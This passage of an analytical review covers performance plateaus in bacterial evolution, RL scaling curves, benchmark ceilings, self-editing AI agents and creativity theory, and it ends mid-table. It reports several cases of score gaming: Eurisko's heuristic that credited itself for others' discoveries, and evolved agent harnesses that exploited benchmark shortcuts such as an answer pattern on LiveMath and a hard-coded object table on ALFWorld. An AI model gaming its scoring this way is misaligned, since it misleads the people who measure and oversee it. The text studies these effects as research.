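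Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, then ran more than 1,100 new competitions with samples from generations 40,000, 50,000 and 60,000. They used nine of the populations, since the standard test no longer worked for the other three. All nine had improved. Between generations 40,000 and 60,000, the curve with a ceiling predicted a gain of 1.3% and the power law, which has no ceiling, predicted 3.9%. The observed gain was 5.1%. The original curves had been fitted to data up to generation 50,000. For the 10,000 generations after that, they predicted gains of 0.5% and 1.7%. The observed gain was 2.7%, so if anything even the power law underestimated the improvement.

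This trend could have been an artifact of how fitness was measured. Fink and Manhart (2026), in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, compared two common measures, a strain's advantage per generation and its advantage per growth cycle. In a simulated population, the advantage per cycle levelled off while the advantage per generation kept rising. When they reanalysed the real competitions, both measures gave the same long-term trend but often ranked the twelve populations differently.

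The success of the power law does not establish that fitness has no limit, because the law could hold for millions of generations and then fail. Different causes can also produce similar curves. Wiser and his co-authors derived the power law by assuming that beneficial mutations compete with one another and that each tends to help less in a fitter strain. *An individual-based model for the Lenski experiment* (2016) derives a similar law under assumptions that exclude the competition between mutations. *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics* (2014) reports that a slowing fitness curve alone does little to distinguish the competing explanations. Without knowing the mechanism, a forecaster has less reason to trust the curve far beyond the data.

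One population, labelled Ara+1, was at least 4% less fit than any other at all three time points, and it also improved the least. Someone who studied only Ara+1 might have set the ceiling too low, because the other eight populations did better in the same conditions. Another population evolved the ability to feed on citrate, which none of the others could use. Lenski and colleagues had to leave it out because the standard competitions no longer measured its fitness properly, so the later part of the curve omits the experiment's most striking innovation.

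### Sigmoid curves in reinforcement learning

AI researchers face the same choice of curves when they ask how far reinforcement learning can take a model. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted S-shaped curves, or sigmoids, to training runs that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total (one GPU-hour is an hour's work by one graphics processor). Their formula is

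R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

Here R(C) is the pass rate, the average share of attempts that succeed, after training compute C. R₀ is the starting pass rate, and A is the asymptote, the level the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its eventual gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 2, the model has made 80% of the gain at twice C_mid and 94% at four times C_mid.

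Most runs trained a model with eight billion parameters on mathematics problems with checkable answers. The researchers held back 1,000 problems and had the model attempt each one 16 times after every 100 training steps. In the largest run, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and extrapolated it to 100,000, and the later results closely matched the prediction. Extrapolating from the first 8,000 GPU-hours to 16,000 was also accurate for the more stable training methods.

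This is good evidence that the performance of a particular training method is predictable over a doubling of compute. It is weaker evidence that the method has a ceiling, because every sigmoid has an asymptote and the fit only decides where it lies. Khatri and colleagues also state that the formula applies to a fixed model and fixed training data. Several changes moved A:

| Change | Effect on the asymptote A |
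|---|---|
| More precise arithmetic in the model's final layer | rose from 0.52 to 0.61 |
| A different formula for turning rewards into weight changes | large rise |
| Maximum answer length raised from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens | rose, with slower early progress |
| More problems in each training step | rose, with slower early progress |
| A much larger model | large rise |
| A different way of normalising rewards | little change |

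Three repeat runs of one method gave a margin of error of about 0.02 for A, so the rise of 0.09 from better arithmetic is unlikely to be noise. The rise came from reducing small numerical mismatches between the part of the system that generates answers and the part that trains on them. The model and the problems stayed the same, so the lower asymptote was a limit of that training set-up and is little evidence of what the model could learn.

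The effects don't simply add up. Khatri and colleagues combined their best choices into one method, then reversed them one at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours each. Most of these runs approached nearly the same asymptote. Even reversing the change in arithmetic made little difference, although it mattered for the larger model. Something the runs shared might have set the limit, such as the model's size, the training problems or the maximum answer length. The researchers could change at least two of these limits, since a larger model and longer answers each raised the asymptote.

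*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the sigmoid with a curve that has no upper limit, in which each doubling of compute adds the same amount to the score. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model twice, once on mathematics alone and once on mathematics with some coding problems. Over the first 200 steps, each curve explained more than 99% of the variation on average. The researchers then extended both runs to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The mathematics run followed the unlimited curve more closely, while the mixed run levelled off as the sigmoid predicted.

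So which curve fit better depended on the training data. Forecasts for coding and planning tests were also less reliable than those for mathematics. Some of the ambiguity is unavoidable, because the middle of a sigmoid is almost straight when compute is on a logarithmic scale. With B = 1, the sigmoid and the straight line tangent to it at C_mid differ by less than 1% of the eventual gain between half and twice C_mid. At four times C_mid, the sigmoid has reached 80% of the gain and the line 85%. At ten times C_mid, the figures are 91% and 108%.

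The unlimited curve can't be right forever either, since a pass rate can't exceed 100%. That limit is trivial because the scale imposes it. The interesting claim is that a system will level off well below 100%.

### When a test runs out of room

A benchmark score can seem to reach a ceiling while the system is still improving. Suppose a system starts with a 50% error rate and halves it every round. Its score goes from 50% to 75%, 87.5%, 93.8% and 96.9%. Each gain is half the last, even though the system removes the same share of its remaining errors every round.

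The bounded and exponential columns in the table of draws can describe the same search, measured on two scales. If a quality x is exponentially distributed, then 1 − e^(−x) is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If 1 − e^(−x) is a test score, the error rate is e^(−x), and x counts how many times the system has cut that rate by a factor of about 2.7. So x can grow without limit even though the score can't exceed 1.

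Which scale matters depends on how the system is used. Suppose a task has 1,000 steps, each of which must be correct, and errors are independent. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time completes the whole task about 0.004% of the time. At 99.9% accuracy per step, it completes the task 37% of the time, and at 99.99%, 90% of the time. On a benchmark of single steps, the improvement from 99% to 99.99% would be less than one percentage point.

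Faulty questions lower the apparent ceiling further. If 5 of 100 answers in the marking key are wrong, a perfect solver scores 95%, and a system that scores higher must be giving some wrong answers. Sampling error also hides small gains. At a true score of 95%, the result on 100 fresh questions typically varies by about 2 points either way, so an improvement of half a point could not be distinguished from chance variation. Lenski and colleagues faced this problem too, and ran about 40 competitions per population at each time point to detect gains of a few per cent.

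Results can also level off on one test while still rising on another. In Khatri and colleagues' runs with fewer problems per training step, scores on outside benchmarks stagnated early while the pass rate on the held-back problems kept rising. A researcher who saw only the outside benchmarks could have concluded that training had stopped working.

### What would count as evidence of a ceiling

The most useful test is to change the method, the training data, the verifier and the amount of compute in turn, and see whether the asymptote changes. If a new method raises it, the old limit belonged to the method. If a better verifier raises it, the system could already produce better answers but the loop was failing to select them. Khatri and colleagues varied the method, the model and the compute extensively, but they relied on automatic checks of final answers and mostly used one set of problems.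 Their asymptotes are limits of particular training set-ups, and most of them moved with the right change to the set-up.

Even if none of these changes raises the asymptote on its own, a combination might. For example, a better verifier may not help until a new method produces answers that the old verifier would have rejected. The case for a ceiling is stronger when very different methods, developed independently, approach the same level. Even then, they may share an obstacle, such as the same base model or the same faulty questions.

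The tests need problems that the best current system fails but a better one could solve. Where such problems are hard to write, researchers can measure how long a task the system can complete without error, or compare two versions directly, as Lenski's group does with bacteria. However, *The stagnation paradox* points out that a strain that wins in competition does not necessarily grow faster on its own. An AI system could likewise become better at beating its predecessors without solving any more problems.

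Researchers should also publish their forecasts before collecting the data, and include a curve with no ceiling as a rival. The forecasts must extend to enough compute for the curves to differ measurably. In the example with B = 1, suppose the eventual gain is 30 percentage points. At four times C_mid, the two curves differ by only 1.4 points, which the variation between runs could easily hide. At ten times C_mid, they differ by 5 points. Convincing tests therefore need a lot of compute, which is one reason Cheng and colleagues could conclude so little from a doubling.

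The best evidence of a ceiling would be an explanation of why performance levels off where it does. The counting argument for sorting five items is one such explanation, but nobody has a comparable one for why a language model should stop at a pass rate of 61%. Researchers could start by examining the attempts that still fail. If most of them reach the length limit before producing an answer, the apparent ceiling should rise when the model can write for longer, as it did in Khatri and colleagues' experiments.

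## Agents that rewrite their own strategies

When a training run levelled off, Khatri and colleagues had to find the obstacle and change the set-up. Some systems try to do this themselves by editing the procedure that produces their improvements. In principle, such a system could get past a plateau that its original procedure never would.

### Eurisko

In the mid-1970s Douglas Lenat wrote AM, a program that explored mathematics. It began with about a hundred elementary concepts, such as sets and lists, and some 250 heuristics, rules of thumb for changing a concept or judging whether it was interesting. AM arrived at numbers, multiplication and primes, and then found fewer and fewer interesting concepts. Lenat thought its heuristics suited sets better than numbers, and AM had no way to write new ones. His next program, Eurisko, stored heuristics in the same form as concepts, so one heuristic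 could modify another.

Eurisko's best-known success was in a science-fiction wargame in which players design a fleet within a budget. Its fleets won the American national tournament in 1981, and again in 1982 after the organisers changed the rules. Lenat had regularly reviewed its results and discarded the poor ones, and he credited the win about 60% to himself and 40% to Eurisko.

The program also produced a heuristic that exploited its scoring system. Heuristics gained value when they helped to discover something good, and this one rose almost to the top of the scale. Lenat found that it only added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another heuristic succeeded.

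In 1984 Lenat and John Seely Brown explained why AM had worked and why it later stopped producing useful concepts. AM created new concepts by making small changes to short Lisp programs. One such program tested whether two lists were equal by comparing their first items and then the rest of each list in the same way. If the comparison of first items is removed, the program tests only whether the lists have the same length, which leads to the idea of number. Lisp is so close to this kind of mathematics that a small edit had a good chance of producing a meaningful concept. As AM moved away from its starting concepts, the programs grew longer and most edits produced nonsense. Heuristics were long programs too, so Lenat had to design a new notation for them before small edits became useful again.

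On this account, the early discoveries depended a lot on a notation that people supplied. Language models weaken the argument because the edits they propose usually make sense, even in long programs. But the models also learned to propose such edits from code that people wrote, and a sensible edit may not improve the program.

### The cost of keeping a rule

Useful discoveries can also slow a system down. In the 1980s Steven Minton worked on PRODIGY, a planning program that learned rules from the problems it solved. Before each decision it had to check which rules applied, and this took time whether or not any of them did. Minton therefore valued a rule by

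utility = (average saving when it applies × how often it applies) − average cost of checking it.

Suppose a rule saves 10 seconds on one problem in a hundred and takes 0.2 seconds to check on every problem. Its utility is 10 × 0.01 − 0.2 = −0.1 seconds per problem. A hundred such rules make the program 10 seconds slower per problem, although each rule is correct and sometimes helps. Minton addressed this by estimating the utility of each rule and deleting those that took more time to check than they saved.

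A larger library gives a language model more text to read, and irrelevant text can mislead it. Tam and colleagues' agents did better on average when they deleted lessons that had gone unused for five rounds, much as Minton would have predicted. This limit on the library's useful size comes from how a system retrieves its skills, so better indexing can raise it without changing the skills.

### An improver applied to itself

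STOP, which Eric Zelikman and colleagues published in 2023, is an early version of the idea with language models. Its improver is a short program that receives another program and a scoring function, asks a model for several better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. The improver can also receive its own code:

I₁ = I₀(u, I₀), I₂ = I₁(u, I₁), and so on.

Here u scores an improver by how well the programs it improves perform on a set of tasks. The model's weights never change. The average score rose over the rounds with GPT-4 but fell with the weaker GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. A plausible explanation is that a weaker model proposes more harmful edits, and a damaged improver then produces the next one. The result is old, but it shows that the same loop can raise or lower scores depending on the model it uses.

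Jenny Zhang and colleagues' Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) protects itself from bad edits by keeping many versions. Its name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine of 2003, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change is beneficial. The newer system replaces the proof with a test. It starts with one coding agent in an archive and repeats five steps:

1. It picks a parent from the archive at random. Agents with higher scores are more likely to be picked, and agents that already have many offspring are less likely.
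2. A fixed routine examines the parent's code and past results and writes an instruction about what to improve.
3. The parent follows the instruction and edits a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks and, if it does well enough, 50 more.
5. If it works, it joins the archive, even if its parent scored higher.

The last step allows for improvements that first require a worse version. Suppose an agent's chance of being picked is proportional to its score divided by one plus its number of offspring. An agent that scores 40% and has three offspring then gets a weight of 10, while one that scores 20% and has none gets a weight of 20. A loop that kept only the best version would never return to the second agent.

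*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the machine's score on the tasks used in the search rose from 14.0% to 38.0% over 80 rounds. On the full benchmark, most of which the agents had not seen, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%, so about 70% of the gain carried over.

### Editing the editor

The routine in the second step of the Darwin Gödel Machine never changes. The machine can still get better at improving itself, because it is tested on programming and editing its own code is also programming. An agent that learned to review papers or write poems would not necessarily get better at editing its own code.

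A hyperagent removes this restriction by combining two parts in one editable program. The task agent does the task, and the meta agent modifies both the task agent and itself. Zhang and colleagues ran hyperagents for 100 rounds on two tasks at once: predicting whether a conference had accepted a paper, and writing the reward function that trains a simulated four-legged robot. The median results of five runs on unseen test tasks were as follows.

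| System | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand to these tasks | 0.590 | 0.348 |

The zeros for paper review are misleading because the starting agent gave its verdicts in the wrong format. Part of the rise to 0.710 came from learning to format its answers correctly. The difference between hyperagents and the hand-adapted machine was not statistically significant.

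The version without an archive used every new agent as the next parent, good or bad. Its failure shows that such a loop needs some selection, but a fairer test of the archive would compare it with a loop that keeps a change only if the score rises.

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the learned way of improving agents transferred to a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They started with hyperagents from the earlier runs, kept the meta agent fixed this time, and measured how much it could raise the test score in 50 rounds. The median gain was 0.0 with the original meta agent and 0.630 with the transferred hyperagents. Transferring only the meta agent gave nearly the same gain, 0.620, while transferring only the task agent gave 0.100. The improvement therefore came mostly from the transferred procedure for making changes.

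One hyperagent wrote a tool that compared the average score of its last five versions with that of the five before. The procedure also included a written memory, which recorded, for instance, that version 55 judged papers most accurately but rejected too many, that version 64 was better balanced, and that a later correction had gone too far. This procedure was more careful than that of the models in Stroganov's experiment, which never accounted for the possibility that an apparent gain was luck.

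In a longer run of 200 rounds, with everything editable, transferred hyperagents reached 0.640 on grading and those that started from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that could easily be chance. The head start saved time, but there is no good evidence that it raised the final level. Zhang and colleagues state that their results do not establish unbounded or accelerating improvement. The main experiments kept the model, tasks, tests and rule for picking parents fixed.

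### More levels

If editing the improver helps, editing the process that improves it might help more. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (Zhou, 2026) uses one fixed model at three levels. At the bottom, a harness does the task. An "evolver" rewrites the harness, and a "meta-evolver" rewrites the evolver's strategy, including how it chooses which version to start from and which to keep. The code that runs the meta-evolver is frozen, so there is no further level of rewriting.

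Zhou tested the system on text-based games. Compared with the initial harness, progress rose by 39.3 percentage points in BabyAI, 33.0 in Crafter, 25.0 in TextWorld and 15.0 in MiniHack. It did not rise in NLE, a version of the very difficult dungeon game NetHack. The gains combine the effects of all the levels, so they don't show how much the meta-evolver contributed. Zhou also switched off the model's reasoning while it played, and a good harness may have made up for some of the missing reasoning.

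Zhou attributes the limits to two causes. The evolver needs feedback that distinguishes better harnesses from worse ones, and the model must already be capable of the task. Adding another level does not relax either requirement. If every version of the harness scores close to zero, the meta-evolver has as little to learn from as the evolver.

### The same budget without self-editing

A loop that edits its harness attempts the same tasks many times, which would raise its score even without the edits. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares such loops with simpler ways of using the same budget. The comparison uses Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer. Every method got five attempts per task, and the table gives average scores for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and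 GPT-5.4 mini. When tests were available, a task counted as solved if any of the five attempts passed, but without them the agent had to rely on its own judgement.

| Method | Without tests (%) | With tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original harness, one attempt | 68.2 | 67.6 |
| Five independent attempts | 72.3 | 82.0 |
| Five attempts, each revising the last | 69.3 | 87.1 |
| Evolving one harness for all tasks | 67.4 | 79.0 |
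| Evolving a separate harness for each task | 71.8 | 85.6 |

Evolving a shared harness did worse than five independent attempts in both conditions. Without tests, it was no better than leaving the harness alone.

An evolved harness can be reused, whereas the five attempts must be repeated for every new task, so one can argue that the relevant comparison is a single attempt with each harness. With tests to guide the search, the evolved harness scored 69.7% and the original 67.6%. This 2.1-point gain is hard to distinguish from noise, since GPT-5.4 mini's score with the original harness differed by 2.5 points between the two sets of runs. Wang and colleagues also found that the evolved harnesses generalised poorly to tasks outside the search. However, five rounds is a short search compared with the 80 or more that Zhang and colleagues used.

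Results were better on games. Evolving a harness for a particular game beat repeated revision with a fixed harness by 80% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, and by 11% on the games in the EdgeBench benchmark. Wang and colleagues point out that these games leave a lot of room for improvement, have unfamiliar rules and give detailed feedback along the way. This fits Zhou's results fairly well, except that a game can also be too hard for any harness to help.

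### Shortcuts, computation and the rest

A higher score can also come from quirks of the benchmark. Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, divide the gain of an evolved harness into three parts. They run the original harness with as much computation as the evolved one uses, and they run the evolved harness with every shortcut they can find disabled. If S is the score, then

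- overfitting = S(evolved) − S(evolved, shortcuts disabled)
- extra computation = S(original, same computation) − S(original)
- remainder = S(evolved, shortcuts disabled) − S(original, same computation).

The three parts add up to the total gain. Suppose evolution raises a score from 40 to 70, the original harness reaches 46 with the extra computation, and the evolved harness falls to 55 without its shortcuts. Then 15 of the 30 points come from overfitting, 6 from computation and 9 from everything else.

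Ding and colleagues applied this to 25 combinations of model, benchmark and evolution method, of which 21 showed a significant gain. On average, overfitting accounted for 54% of the gain and extra computation for 14%. The remaining 32% is an upper limit on general improvement, because an audit can miss shortcuts.

LiveMath, a multiple-choice test of advanced mathematics, shows how such a shortcut works. In 21 of the 35 questions used in the search, one option stated that another option was correct but that a stronger result could be proved, and this option was right every time. All three evolution methods found the pattern and produced instructions for the agent to choose that option. One small model later correctly answered all 53 test questions that included this kind of option, and 22 of the 71 others.

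On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, the evolved harness for the smallest model scored 100% without using the model. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, had written the harness as a 503-line program with a table of where to look for tomatoes, soap and 45 other objects. Ding and colleagues suspect that Opus had already learned about the benchmark in training. If so, the harness's very good results on unseen games are weaker evidence of a general strategy than such results would normally be.

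The results were different for software problems from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. In the five settings with a significant gain, an average of about 90% of the gain remained after the audit. But two of the harnesses in which the audit found no shortcuts did worse than the original on new problems, so part of the apparent general improvement may have come from an undetected shortcut or from luck in selecting the best harness.

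The study also measured SkillOpt, which edits only a written document of skills. SkillOpt produced significant gains in three of six settings: 46.2 points on ALFWorld, 45.7 on LiveMath and 10.4 on SWE-bench. Overfitting accounted for 44% of the ALFWorld gain and 88% of the LiveMath gain, and the audit found none in the SWE-bench gain. A written skill can therefore contain a memorised answer instead of a strategy, as code did in the Quran experiment.

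### Longer searches

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Evo-Bench*, tried to measure how well models improve a harness, separately from how well they do the tasks. Nine models each revised the same simple harness for the same task model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with up to 20 rounds and 48 hours. The tasks involved web search, office work and general assistance, and the final test used tasks that were not used during the revisions. The starting harness scored 29.7, the best revision, by GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 46.3, and a combination of human-written harnesses scored 47.5.

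Nearly all of the gain came from search tasks. The original harness could run commands but had no web search tool, and it scored 11.7 on these tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 raised the score to 46.5, nearly matching the human-written harness at 46.7. On office work, the original harness scored 38.4, and no model raised that above 41.7. Adding an obvious missing tool is a real improvement, but it can be done only once, so the early gains are a poor guide to later ones.

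Most models stopped before using up their budget, either because they proposed invalid code or because they kept going over the same ideas. Qwen3.7-Max stopped after 15 rounds, having used only about a fifth of its permitted steps. Huang and colleagues also gave Qwen3.7-Max and GLM-5.2 budgets of 24, 36 and 48 hours. Both models' final test scores rose with each extension, so neither had reached a ceiling at 24 or 36 hours.

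The other budget curve, which tracks progress during the search, is harder to interpret. It averages the best score so far over all rounds. That score can't fall, so the average tends to rise in a longer search even if the later rounds find nothing. GLM-5.2's curve rose steeply up to 36 hours and then flattened, while its score on the final test kept rising. Huang and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so small differences between budgets or models may be due to chance.

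### Learning a board game

An agent can also revise its strategy by taking notes. In July the research organisation Epoch AI tested this with *Earthborne Rangers*, an obscure card-based game in which a player can complete up to 21 objectives. Agents played it 10 or 30 times, could write notes between games, and knew that only the last fifth of the games would count. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reports that their scores stayed roughly flat, far below an expert's 20 objectives.

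The agents made two main mistakes. First, they managed "fatigue" badly. Fatigue removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when none are left. An expert takes about 0.6 points of fatigue per round and a random player takes 3.5, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both took 2.1. Second, the agents kept choosing similar decks, although the best deck may yield twice as many objectives as the worst. Two older models tried four to five times as many decks as Opus 4.8.

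The plateau did not last long. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, the benchmark's regularly updated page, now measures learning by comparing an agent's best score in the last two of ten games with its best score when it plays only two. In July the difference was zero or negative. By October Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives after practice in one version of the test, and other leading models gained two or three. Epoch changed the instructions and scoring during this period, so raw scores are hard to compare across months, but the learning measure compares each model with itself.

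GPT-6 Astra made a large jump by exploiting a single card that bypasses much of the game's difficulty. The best human player had used the same card. Earlier models had played it without making full use of it, and banning it did not significantly change the scores of several of them. Epoch banned the card to measure broader learning, although finding such a card is arguably a good example of learning from experience.

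Some of the remaining limit comes from the agents' notes and the settings around the model. An outside audit found that agents left contradictions in their notes and filled them with irrelevant anecdotes, a problem similar to the one Minton described. Condensing the agents' memory earlier raised GPT-5.5's score by 13.3 percentage points, or nearly three objectives, but lowered Claude Fable 5's by 11.9 points. Playing 18 games instead of 10 made little difference.

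### Finding the cause of a plateau

A self-editing loop can stall because of its model, its judge, its benchmark or its search, and some of these experiments help identify which. In *Evo-Bench*, Gemma-4-31B raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score to 35.9 by revising its harness, while GPT-5.6 Sol raised it to 46.3. Gemma's search was therefore the limit, since DeepSeek-V4-Flash could score higher with a better harness. The final score also depended on the model doing the tasks. When GLM-5.2 revised the harness, a small Qwen model scored 29.2, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 43.5 and GLM-5.2 itself scored 48.4.

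Wang and colleagues' results suggest that the judge was the problem in at least one case. Evolution reduced GPT-5.4's single-attempt score from 75.3% to 69.7% without tests but raised it from 75.9% to 78.6% with them, although some of that rise may be overfitting. On LiveMath, the problem is the benchmark, because scores can rise without any improvement in mathematics. Either the model or the feedback could have caused the failure on NLE, and Zhou's experiment can't separate them.

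These causes would be easier to separate if each version started from a copy of the same stalled loop, had the same budget, and changed only one part, as in the tests for a ceiling. One copy would continue unchanged, and another would use its budget for repeated attempts with the old harness. Each of the others would have one change: a stronger task model, a different model to propose edits, or a more informative judge. All the copies would then be tested on new tasks from a different source. For NLE, the most useful change would be to reward small steps towards the goal while keeping the same model.

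Another condition would give the stalled system a good strategy written by an expert. If the model follows it and does much better, the model was capable of using the strategy but the search had failed to find it. If the score hardly changes, the model probably can't carry it out. Epoch tried this in July. Its guide raised scores by 2 to 3.5 objectives, but the agents remained far below expert level, which suggested that execution was the main problem. A later guide with step-by-step instructions helped more, so the agents' apparent inability to execute the strategy was partly due to how the first guide explained it.

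## What makes a strategy new rather than a recombination

An agent that gets past a plateau may have only recombined what it already had, rather than found anything new. In one sense this is always true, because every program is a combination of its machine's basic operations, and every formal proof is a combination of axioms and inference steps. Engineers can build any digital logic circuit from a single component, the NAND gate, so if we count only that gate as the starting material, every processor is a recombination.

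The claim that a strategy is new rather than a recombination is informative only if we specify the parts and the reference set, meaning the strategies that count as already known. The pairing trick for summing 1 to 100 recombines addition, halving and multiplication, but it is still new to a system that has only ever added term by term. The choice of parts can also determine in advance whether a strategy counts as new. In the spider maze, the winning plan was a combination of known parts once He and Lieder added certain features to their model, which could not reach the plan without them.

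### New to whom, and in what way

In *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009), Margaret Boden, a philosopher of cognitive science, calls an idea P-creative (for psychological) if it is new to the person who has it, and H-creative (for historical) if it is also new in history. A pupil who works out the pairing trick unaided is creative only in the psychological sense.

For a language model, "new to the individual" could mean absent from its earlier outputs or absent from its training data. In *Creative Priming*, Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) judge novelty against a record of a model's earlier behaviour. They consider historical novelty, meaning that no one has done something before, nearly impossible to validate outside narrow cases such as open conjectures in mathematics. But that record doesn't show what was in the training data, and a model may use a method for the first time even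 though the data described it a hundred times. Researchers who claim novelty should therefore state whether they are comparing a strategy with the model's outputs, its training data or everything people have done.

Boden also distinguishes three ways of reaching a new idea. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when William Harvey described the heart as a pump. Exploratory creativity searches a space of possibilities, such as a musical style or a chemical theory, without changing the rules that define it. Transformational creativity changes one of those rules, which allows ideas that the old space excluded. Her example is the chemist Friedrich von Kekulé, who proposed that benzene is a ring at a time when chemists assumed that carbon atoms formed open strings.

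By this standard, a program can make a famous discovery by exploration alone. The BACON programs, first developed in the 1970s, found Kepler's third law and Ohm's law from experimental data. Boden points out that their designers had told them to look for mathematical relationships, while the scientists' greater achievement was to ask whether any existed in nature.

Schapiro, Black and Varshney (2025), in *Transformational Creativity in Science*, propose a way to measure how much changing a rule would transform a field. They represent the field as a network in which each rule points to the rules it depends on, and axioms are the rules that depend on no others. A rule's transformative potential is the number of other rules that depend on it, directly or indirectly. In geometry, the rule that a triangle's angles add up to 180 degrees depends on the parallel postulate, so changing the postulate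 changes the rule. They prove that an axiom always has the highest count, because anything that depends on a rule also depends on everything that rule depends on.

The count measures how much a change would disturb, which is different from how much it would improve. It also depends on how the field is written down. For example, given the other axioms of ordinary plane geometry, a mathematician can assume the 180-degree rule and derive the parallel postulate from it, which swaps their places in the network.

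### Objections to the categories

Boden concedes that there is no clear boundary between exploration and transformation. Any change to the rules, however trivial, allows something they used to exclude, so someone has to judge whether the change is superficial or fundamental.

*A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems* (Wiggins, 2006) distinguishes the rules that define a space of ideas from the technique an individual uses to search it. An expert organist and a beginner can share the rules of Bach's harmony but differ in how well they apply them. The rules may therefore allow an idea that a given technique never reaches, in which case the searcher needs a better technique rather than new rules. Self-improving reasoners are often in this position, as when they miss the pairing trick.

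Wiggins also doubts that transformation is always the greater achievement. Changing a rule may add a single minor idea, while a search under the old rules may find something that everyone else missed. He treats transformation as exploration one level up, because a system can search among sets of rules just as it searches among ideas. Boden replies that transformation still differs from exploration because it changes some rules of the original space, even if the process that changes them stays fixed. The two descriptions are compatible. For example, Zhang and colleagues' hyperagents changed their own technique for making improvements while the rule for picking parents stayed the same.

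*Disclosure and dissolution* (2026) objects that academics use Boden's vocabulary to classify AI output as "sophisticated search" and so keep it subordinate. Some academics may have this motive, but that doesn't show that any particular classification is wrong. The objection is a good reason to set the criteria before finding out who or what produced a result.

### Whether language-model agents can transform a field

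Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, accept that agents built on language models can combine and explore, but argue that they cannot transform. Their argument has four premises:

1. A language model chooses each action by sampling from a probabilistic model of human language, so it follows the rules it has learned and does not break them.
2. An agent's tools come either from people or from the same model, so they don't remove this limit.
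3. Transformation requires hyperpolation, which means going outside the dimensions in which the known examples vary, and current systems only work within those dimensions.
4. Transformation also requires creative abduction, which is inventing a new law to explain the evidence, and current systems only generalise from examples and deduce.

An agent that samples from a model of human language can produce text that no one has written before. Language models normally give every possible next word a probability above zero, so any finite text could appear, including a description of a future theory. This argument is weak by itself, because random typing could also produce any text. It matters how small the probability is. Franceschelli and Musolesi also make an exception for models that further training has pushed away from the human pattern. Reinforcement learning against a checker might do this,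 but experiments are needed to find out.

Programs often surprise the people who write them, which weakens the premise about tools. A model can write an ordinary search program that checks ten million cases and returns one that the model would almost never have proposed. Boden describes how researchers at the University of Sussex used an evolutionary algorithm to design oscillator circuits in real hardware. To their amazement, it produced a primitive radio receiver that picked up signals from a nearby computer monitor. Its behaviour depended partly on a soldering iron that someone had left plugged in. Boden accepts that nobody could confidently plan for such an accident, so the example supports only the claim that a mechanical search can go beyond what its designers foresaw.

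In a geometric example of hyperpolation, someone who has seen only the circle x² + y² = 1 might guess that its natural extension to three dimensions is the sphere x² + y² + z² = 1. Infinitely many surfaces contain that circle, so a person or a machine has to add an assumption, such as symmetry, to choose one. Franceschelli and Musolesi report no experiment in which models fail to do this, and they suspect that testing for transformational creativity may be an unsolvable problem, which would make their own denial hard to test too.

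Suzuki and Banaei-Kashani (2025), in *Universe of Thoughts*, asked models to attempt something close to transformation. In one of their procedures, the model changes an assumption of the problem, keeps the fixed requirements and solves the altered version. With GPT-4o, now an old model, this procedure did best on two design tasks, traffic control for a one-lane bridge and an electricity tariff, with ten attempts at each. On 100 tasks that asked for scientific hypotheses, a procedure that kept the assumptions fixed did best. The assumption-changing procedure sometimes found a meaningful change but failed to carry its consequences into the final hypothesis. Because people wrote the instruction to change an assumption, the results are better evidence that a model can do this when asked than that it would think of doing so itself.

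The premise about abduction comes from *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026), which uses general relativity as its case study. Einstein described discovery as a jump from experience to axioms, followed by deduction, and Zahavy argues that language models have no mechanism for the jump. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions but world models might* reports that Zahavy concedes a model can pick the best explanation from known candidates, as a doctor does, and could probably derive general relativity if given Einstein's assumptions. He denies that it can invent a cause for which "no linguistic template exists yet".

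But Einstein had templates too. Bernhard Riemann had described curved spaces in 1854, and physicists had long known that all bodies fall at the same rate in a vacuum. Einstein therefore did not invent a cause if that means using no existing ideas. If inventing a cause means connecting existing ideas in a sufficiently unlikely way, it is a matter of degree, and a model might do it. The evidence about models is also thin. Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann (2026), in *LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire*, call LLMs' capacity for abduction "poorly understood".

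The argument therefore doesn't show that transformation is impossible for these agents. It is more persuasive as a description of what agents had done by April 2026. Franceschelli and Musolesi's leading example at that time was a physics formula that GPT-5.2 found by spotting a pattern in simpler expressions. They expect any transformation to be visible in results such as a new programming paradigm or a new non-Euclidean geometry.

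### A graded scale

A yes-or-no verdict on transformation leaves out most of what matters for self-improvement. The scale below has five grades instead.

| Grade | What the system does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Chooses a strategy it already has | Deciding whether to round 54 × 78 up or down |
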